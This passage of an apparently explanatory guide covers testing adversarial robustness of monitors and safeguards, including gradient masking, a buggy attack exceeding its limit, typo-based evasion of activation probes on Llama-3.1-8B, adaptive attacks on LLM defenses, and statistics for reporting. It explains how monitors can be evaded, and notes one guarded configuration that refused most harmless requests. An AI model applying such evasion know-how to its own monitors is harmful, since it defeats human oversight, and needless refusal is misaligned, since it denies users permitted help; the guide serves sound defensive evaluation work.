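| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built against an average of the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| After further refinement | 11.3% | about 14% |

The standard attack with 500 steps already did better than AutoAttack, probably because the extra steps compensated for some of the noise. The biggest improvement on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average of the layers while building the attack. The attack then reliably fooled the classifier. This could be because CrossMax had made the defense robust or because it had hidden the gradients.

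To find out which, Zhang and colleagues gave the same pictures to the full defense with CrossMax restored. Its accuracy fell to 32.6%, compared with 54.0% on pictures built from its own gradients. Pictures built without CrossMax should not fool the full defense more often than pictures built with it, so CrossMax was masking gradients. Averaging over draws, the EOT method described earlier, then removed part of the noise.

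The final figures are much lower than the original ones, but the defense kept some of its robustness. Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The sample was only 100 pictures, so a measured accuracy of 11.3% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 19%. Running the evaluation ten times on the same pictures doesn't narrow that interval.

### An attack that exceeded its limit

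The first version of the evaluation reported much lower accuracies, 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains why. The attack ran in several rounds, and each round could change a pixel by up to 8/255. The code measured this change from the previous round's picture instead of the original, so the total change could exceed 8/255.

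Fort reran the code and found that the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. The default was 20 rounds, enough to reach 160/255, or 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than enough to turn any picture gray, so an accuracy near zero did not measure robustness at the intended limit. Fort discovered the error when his own attack, which tracked the size of the changes, gave different results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake within days.

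Two of the four evaluators, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also helped develop the constructed test, so even experienced evaluators can make such errors. Most of the checks above are meant to catch attacks that are too weak, but this attack was too strong. The corrected version uses a separate script to score the finished pictures. Such a script should load the original and attacked pictures, measure the largest change to any pixel, and reject any picture over the limit. It should then run the complete defense with fresh random draws, without using any of the attack's code.

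A scoring script won't catch every error. Pintor and colleagues found that the standard attack in four widely used software libraries returned the last picture it had tried, even when an earlier one had succeeded. In one evaluation, this discarded successes on 23% of the pictures. The attack has to save each success as it finds it, because the scoring script can check only the pictures the attack returns.

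Fort also disputes how weak the defense is. For a stronger version that uses predictions from all 54 layers of its network, he reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that stay within the limit. This is compatible with the corrected figure of about 14%, because the models and attacks differ and both estimates are uncertain.

His other objection is that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed two attacked pictures and a short list of labels, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong labels as the classifier. If a change makes a house look like a road to people, calling it a road is hardly an error. Two selected pictures can't show how often this happens, but testers should look at a sample of their successful attacks before counting them.

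### What a clean checklist proves

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking in their 2018 study, and the checks above cover all of them:

- a single-step attack does better than one with many steps
- an attack without gradients does better than one with them
- an unlimited attack doesn't reach 100% success
- random search finds successes that the gradient attack misses
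- a larger limit doesn't increase the success rate

Each sign is a good reason to distrust an attack. Some developers also treat the absence of all five as proof that gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, disproved this with a defense that adds random noise inside the network. The defense showed none of the five signs. They tested it on photographs from 100 classes, allowing each pixel to change by 2/255, and measured these accuracies:

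| Attack | Without noise | With noise | With noise, gradients averaged over 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.2% | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| Ten steps | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |

The noise seemed to add about five percentage points of robustness, but once the attack averaged its gradients, the network with noise was slightly weaker than the one without it. The noise had weakened the single-step and ten-step attacks by similar amounts, so the ten-step attack still did better throughout, as it should, and comparing the two did not reveal the problem. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist but warn that it may still miss some cases.

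Papers still rely on these signs. *MPD-SGR* (2025) concludes from the five tests that it found no gradient obfuscation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) offers similar comparisons as evidence, but says only that its results are consistent with sound gradients. Both defenses may be sound, but these tests can't show that they are. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, found no single procedure that handles gradient masking across deterministic, randomized and agent-based systems. Carlini and colleagues call their much longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and say that some of the strongest known defenses don't meet every item on it.

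### Ordinary typing errors

An attack should also do more damage than ordinary users do by accident. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested how typing errors affect probes that detect malicious messages to a language model. The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the end of each message, then added an average of 3.3 common errors in spelling, capitalization and punctuation to each test message.

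At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe missed 2.6% of the malicious messages without the errors and 14.6% with them, although nobody had optimized the errors against the probe or looked at its scores. If an elaborate attack evaded this probe only 10% of the time, a tester should conclude that the attack is weak.

Testing for ordinary variation also shows where a monitor is fragile. Most of the errors were near the end of the message, where the probe reads. Probes that read the whole message lost at most half a percentage point. But when David and colleagues put a typing error in every second word, probes that gave the most weight to certain tokens lost about 4 points, and one that averaged all tokens lost 17. Reading more positions therefore helped against errors in one place, but when errors were everywhere, the loss depended on how the probe combined those positions.

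Training the original probe on messages with errors reduced its loss from 12 points to 3.7. Adding a short fixed text after each message and reading the activations at the end of that text reduced the loss to 0.6. These remedies address accidental errors, and the study didn't test them against an attacker who adapts to them. All the probe tests used one layer of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. David and colleagues don't claim that their mixture of errors matches what real users type.

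A change of topic or source can matter more than typing errors. When David and colleagues left whole datasets out of training, the same probe caught only 38.9% of malicious messages with no added errors at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign messages. A tester who measures evasion only on messages like the training data could therefore report a low evasion rate for a monitor that misses most malicious messages from other datasets.

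*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) recommends pairing each attack with harmless requests in the same format and measuring how often the monitor flags the harmless ones. If a monitor stops 95% of attacks written in an unusual format but also flags 90% of harmless requests written that way, it is mostly detecting the format.

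## Reporting the result

A test report needs enough detail for readers to work out which claim the test supports. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) reviewed studies of attacks on language models and found that they often defined the success rate ambiguously. Readers can seldom correct such figures afterwards without detailed records. Testers should therefore save one record per attempt, with the picture, attack, restart, draw, label, score at each layer and whether the monitor raised an alarm.

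### Ten items and why they matter

| What to report | False impression it prevents |
|---|---|
| Threat model: what the attacker knows, may change and must achieve | A monitor that stops attackers without the weights also stops those who have them |
| Decision rule, exactly as deployed | A result for an averaging rule also holds for a majority vote |
| Distribution of the draws, and when the monitor makes a new one | Randomness protects a deployment that reuses one draw for months |
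| Threshold, and the data used to set it | The testers fixed the threshold before they saw the attacks |
| False-positive rate on several harmless datasets | The monitor rarely bothers honest users of any kind |
| Attack budget: steps, draws per step, restarts and queries | A quick attack was a thorough one |
| Success rate at several budgets | The attack had stopped improving when the testers stopped |
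| Every attack tried, with its settings | The monitor withstood everything, when one unreported attack did better |
| Failed attempts, including those that never caused harm | The monitor caught attempts that failed for other reasons |
| Code, the tested model and the saved attack inputs | Other people can check the result without rebuilding everything |

Measuring the false-positive rate on one harmless dataset is not enough, because the rate varies widely between datasets. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested filters for language models on ordinary harmless requests and on harmless requests chosen to be difficult, and found that the false-positive rates differed by a factor of six.

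For detectors, Carlini and colleagues suggest a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Because an adaptive attack targets one threshold, testers should rerun it at two or three thresholds and mark those points on the curve.

A report should also include separate curves showing how the attack's success rate changes with the number of steps and with the permitted change to the picture. Carlini and colleagues say the second curve should continue until the attack succeeds on every picture. For an attack with no limit on changes, they recommend reporting the mean or median size of the change it needed.

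A complete list of attacks can make the testing look more thorough than it was if most of them are variants of one method. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different attacks, each carefully tuned to the defense. The remaining attacks can go in an appendix with their settings.

### The best attack for each picture

Suppose testers run two attacks on 100 pictures. The first succeeds on 30 and the second on 25, with 10 pictures in both groups. A report that picks the better attack for the whole dataset will give a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can run both will succeed on 45%.

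Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to take the worst result for each picture first and average afterwards:

robustness = average over pictures of (lowest result across all attacks)

A result is 1 if the defense withstands the attack and 0 if it fails. Taking the worst result for each picture gives a robustness of 55% in the example, not 70%. Carlini and colleagues note that the two methods often give similar figures in practice. Using the worst result for each picture also prevents inconclusive comparisons in which one defense does better against the first attack and another does better against the second.

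This calculation assumes that the attacker can tell which version will work. An attacker with the weights can check this on their own computer, but one without them may have to send both versions, which makes two attempts and could set off an alarm.

With a randomized monitor, testers choose the version of each picture that evades the monitor on the largest share of draws, then score it on held-out draws so that a lucky choice doesn't inflate the result. Testing more pictures doesn't remove the need for held-out draws, because lucky choices push the result for every picture upward, so the error doesn't average out.

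### Average draw, worst draw and repeated attempts

A randomized monitor has several detection rates, and they can differ greatly. In this invented example, four attacked pictures all have wrong labels, and the monitor has four equally likely draws.

| | Draw A | Draw B | Draw C | Draw D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Picture 2 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
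| Picture 3 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Picture 4 | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

The monitor raises an alarm in 12 of the 16 cases, so its average detection rate is 75%, but under draw D, the worst one, it is only 25%. If the monitor makes a new draw for every request and the attacker sends each picture three times, the chance that at least one attempt evades the monitor is 58% for each of the first two pictures, zero for the third and 88% for the fourth, an average of 51%.

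The average detection rate is the right figure for an attacker who gets one attempt against a fresh draw. An operator who makes one draw per deployment needs the rate for the worst draw, since it may stay in use for months. The true rate under that draw may be lower still, because an attacker who identifies the draw can build pictures for it. If attackers can resend pictures freely, the report should give their success rate after several attempts.

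Testers can find the worst draw if there are few enough to test them all. Otherwise, they can only report the worst one they sampled. After 20 sampled draws, the next one has about a 1 in 21 chance of being worse than all of them.

Comparing two attacks can be meaningless if one gets a single attempt and the other gets many. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that compared two attacks on a language model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. These rates don't show which attack was better, because the first attack picked the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the second had only one answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 independent answers would be harmful 98% of the time.

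Chouldechova and colleagues found that settings with almost the same average success rate per attempt had very different success rates over 49 attempts. This happened because more requests had a small chance of success on each attempt under some settings than under others. A report should therefore include the evasion rate for each picture.

### Why 2,000 results are not 2,000 cases

Suppose testers score 100 attacked pictures on 20 new draws each. They have 2,000 results, but a picture that evades the monitor on one draw is more likely than other pictures to evade it on the next. Statisticians account for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also uses:

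design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of results per picture, and ρ is the correlation between two results for the same picture. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. The 2,000 results count as 2,000 independent cases if ρ is 0, but as only 100 if ρ is 1, because every draw then gives the same result for a given picture.

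Most monitors will be in between. If the pictures' chances of evading the monitor are spread evenly from 0 to 1, ρ is 1/3. The design effect is then 7.3, so the 2,000 results give as much information as about 273 independent cases.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty into two parts, which also shows when more draws stop helping. For pictures and draws, his formula is:

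variance of the average = (variance between pictures + average variance between draws / draws per picture) / number of pictures

In the example, the variance between pictures is 1/12 and the average variance between draws is 1/6. With 100 pictures and one draw each, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Taking 20 draws per picture reduces it to 3.0 points, and unlimited draws would reduce it only to 2.9. Using 400 pictures with 20 draws each would halve the standard error from 3.0 to 1.5 points. A tester who treated the 2,000 results from 100 pictures with 20 draws each as independent would report a standard error of 1.1 points, which is much too small.

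The simplest remedy is to average the results for each picture, then calculate the standard error from those 100 averages. Another is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups of related results, so a tester using this approach would resample each picture together with all its draws. The correction can be large. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

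### Shared draws and attack restarts

Averaging by picture is enough when every picture has its own independent draws. If testers instead score all the pictures on the same 20 secret keys, a weak key will raise the evasion rate for every picture at once. The keys then add uncertainty of their own:

variance of the average = variance between pictures / pictures + variance between keys / keys + remaining variance / (pictures × keys)

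Suppose these variances are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.11. With 100 pictures and 20 keys, the standard error is 3.8 points. With 1,000 pictures and the same keys, it falls only to 2.4 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the keys. Using few keys also makes the usual intervals too narrow. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups (here, keys), and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

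*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of analyzing AI tests may not quantify uncertainty accurately. NIST recommends statistical models that estimate each source of variation separately. It tested this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks and found that it quantified uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. A statistical model of this kind could separate the effects of pictures, keys and restarts.

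An attacker can run many restarts and keep the best result for each picture, so averaging the restarts' results would make the attack look weaker than it is. If an attack uses ten restarts, all ten count toward its budget. To measure how much luck affected the result, testers should repeat the whole attack with ten new restarts each time and report how much the final success rate varies.

Testers who compare two monitors should use the same original pictures for both, attack each monitor separately, and calculate the difference for each picture. Some pictures are easy to attack under either monitor, and taking the difference largely removes this variation. If the two sets of results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if each monitor were tested on an independent set of pictures.

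### When no attack succeeds

If an attack has a true success rate p, the chance that it fails in all 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 2.95%. After 100 failures, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence (one-sided) that the true rate is below about 3%, but not that it is zero.

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so supporting a claim that attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 failed attacks in a row. The trials must also be independent. If 100 pictures never evade the monitor on 20 draws each, the safe count is 100 trials, not 2,000.

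This bound applies only to the attack the testers ran, on pictures like the ones they used. A broken attack can fail 3,000 times against a weak monitor, so the bound is useful only after the checks in the previous section.

### From raw counts to a claim

Suppose a monitor reads five layers of an image classifier, adds fresh random noise to the activations it reads, and raises an alarm when the average score passes a threshold. The noise doesn't affect the classifier's label. The attacker has all the weights, knows the distribution of the noise but can't predict its values, and can change each pixel by at most 0.03. The developer claims that this attacker gets a wrong label without an alarm in fewer than 10% of attempts, and that the monitor's false-positive rate is 1%.

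The testers run three different attacks with ten restarts each. For each picture, they choose the best version on 50 draws and score it on 100 new ones. The invented counts are:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmless pictures used to set the threshold | 100 alarms in 10,000 |
| New harmless pictures from the same camera | 120 alarms in 10,000 |
| Harmless pictures from a second camera | 175 alarms in 5,000 |
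| Pictures attacked | 200 |
| Pictures with a wrong label | 180 |
| Scores on new draws, 100 for each wrong label | 18,000 |
| Scores that raised no alarm | 4,500 |

The evasion rate is 4,500 out of 18,000, or 25%. To get the success rate per attempt, the testers also count 100 failures for each of the 20 pictures that kept their correct label, which gives 4,500 out of 20,000, or 22.5%. The success rate was 17% after 500 steps, 22% after 1,000 and 22.5% after 2,000, so this attack had nearly stopped improving.

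The pictures differ widely in how often they evaded the monitor. Thirty of them evaded it on 90 of the 100 draws, 60 evaded it on 30 draws, and 90 never did. The standard error, calculated from the 200 pictures' averages, is 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 27%. If the attacker gets five attempts per picture and alarms carry no penalty, the expected success rate is 40%.

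The developer's claim is false, since even the lower end of the interval is well above 10%. The false-positive rate on new pictures was also slightly higher than promised, and raising the threshold to correct it would make the monitor easier to evade. The testers can replace the claim with this one:

> The attacker has all the weights, knows the distribution of the noise but can't predict it, and changes no pixel by more than 0.03. Using the best of three attacks for each picture, the attacker got a wrong label without triggering an alarm in 22.5% of single attempts (95% confidence interval 18% to 27%, 200 pictures). With five attempts, the expected success rate is 40%. Stronger attacks may exist. The false-positive rate was 1.2% on new pictures from the same camera and 3.5% on pictures from another camera.

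The monitor raised an alarm in 75% of the harmful outcomes from these attacks, at a measured false-positive rate of 1.2%. Saying that it "stops 77.5% of attacks" would overstate this result, because that figure counts 20 pictures as stopped attacks even though the attacks never produced a wrong label on them.

Reporting the success rate as 22.5%, plus or minus 0.6 points, wrongly treats 20,000 results as independent. The correct margin is 4.3 points, about seven times as large.

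The developer can say only that these attacks succeeded in 22.5% of single attempts, and that an attacker with more attempts or a better method could succeed on more pictures. It would be wrong to report that "attackers can succeed on at most 22.5% of pictures", because 22.5% is an average over single attempts and the attacks evaded the monitor at least once on 90 of the 200 pictures, or 45%.

### How much credit the monitor deserves

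When a monitor runs alongside a model that can refuse requests itself, a low attack success rate doesn't show which one stopped the attacks. In their August 2026 study, Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested WildGuard, a text classifier that blocks harmful requests before they reach a language model. Each block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so the researchers could count blocks separately from the model's own refusals. They used two models and 100 disguised harmful requests per test.

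| What the guard received | Blocks by the guard | Refusals by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder instead of the request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An ordinary results table would describe all three tests the same way. The third test's setup can't occur in deployment, because a real guard never receives the original version of a disguised request. But testers can create it by accident if their software stores both versions and passes the original to the guard. The researchers found code in other test software that could cause this mistake, but they found no published result that it had inflated.

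The guard's share of refusals can overstate its benefit, because the guard may block requests that the model would have refused anyway. To measure the benefit, the researchers also ran the models without a guard. When the guard received what the attacker sent, it lowered the attack success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Giving it the original request instead produced reductions of 38 to 59 points, overstating the real benefit by a factor of three to six.

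In another comparison, on one model, one system refused all 100 harmful requests, and its guard produced 99 of those refusals. The other system refused 91 of 100, and its guard produced none of them. Reporting only the totals would make the two guards look almost equally good.

The study covers text and image guards, not activation monitors, but the same reporting method works for both. Testers should record the monitor's alarms separately from the model's refusals, test the model without the monitor, and check that the monitor reads the activations produced by the attack input itself. They should also test matched harmless requests. The configuration with the lowest attack success rate on Google's Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of these, so much of its apparent safety came from refusing most requests, harmful or not.

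### Advice for testing language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that adaptive attacks defeated most of 12 published language-model defenses, although most had originally reported almost no successful attacks. They draw four lessons for testers:

- A small fixed set of known attacks can mislead, because developers may fit the defense to those examples.
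- Automated attacks are useful, but withstanding them is necessary rather than sufficient evidence of robustness.
- Human attackers should take part, with full details of the defense.
- AI graders can be wrong or open to manipulation, so people need to check the successes.

How much a test needs human attackers depends on the type of system. Nasr and colleagues note that simple gradient attacks on image classifiers work far better than human attackers do, whereas automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable. A test of the invented image monitor can therefore rely mainly on gradient attacks. A test of a language-model monitor also needs skilled human attackers, and the report should state how many took part, how long they worked and what they knew.

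Nasr and colleagues also advise developers to spend time attacking their own defense by hand, which they know best, and to make it easy for others to attack it too. They warn against treating any published attack as a target to beat. A developer who tunes a monitor until it withstands a particular attack can no longer use that attack as an independent test.

### Guidance from official bodies

The AI Security Institute's five steps are the closest official guidance on this subject. The Institute asks developers for a threat model and documented evidence from red-teaming, existing datasets and automated attacks. It also recommends involving third parties and reassessing safeguards regularly, since new attacks appear after deployment. A template turns the principles into questions for developers. The Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example safety case, a structured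 argument that a system's safeguards are adequate. The five steps don't address random draws, decision rules or nested sampling.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming, but some of its advice still applies. It recommends documenting what evaluators changed when refining a test, why, and how the change affected the results, which would cover the attacks tried and the failed attempts. It also recommends checking automated grading against human judgments. According to a footnote, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate validity both within the test and outside it.

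In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST sought comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026. The guide covers setting objectives, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The guide's voluntary practices are for benchmarks, where nobody adapts the questions to defeat the system.

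There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* from GovAI, a research organization rather than an official body. The paper recommends reporting false-positive rates, how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and results for each major deployment configuration. The last recommendation matters for randomized monitors because the same probes may use fresh draws on one platform and a fixed draw on another. Testers still have to rely mainly on research papers for guidance on the timing of draws, separating selection from scoring, and worst-draw results.

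### What to publish

Carlini and colleagues want developers to release their code and the exact model they tested, along with a single command that runs the whole defense on one input. When Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them. Full release makes errors much easier to find, and it has little downside for a research image classifier that isn't used to protect anyone.

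A monitor on a public language model is a harder case, because anyone could copy a working attack input and use it until the operator changes the monitor. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their methods but argue that secrecy would be more dangerous, since developers would keep deploying defenses that only appear robust. This is a good reason to publish results and general methods, but a weaker one to publish inputs that still work against a live system.

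Developers can usually publish the full counts, the design, the decision rule and the distribution of draws. A sound claim already assumes that attackers know the last three. Developers should withhold secret keys, and also the weights if the claim depends on attackers not having them.

Testers can release attack code that runs on an image classifier and give the working language-model inputs only to the operator and an independent evaluator. They can publish the result for each input under a number, without the input's text, so that readers can recalculate the rates and intervals. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld files, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, and release the files after the operator has fixed the weakness. Readers can then use the hash to confirm that the files haven't changed, but until the release only people with access to the files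 can check whether the attack was any good.

The AI Security Institute accepts that developers may withhold commercially sensitive details from some parties and publish a redacted version of their justification. The published version should still include the false-positive rates, the failed attempts and the attacks that worked. It should also name the independent reviewer and state what they could access, because a reviewer who saw only the developer's summary can't confirm that the attacks were strong.
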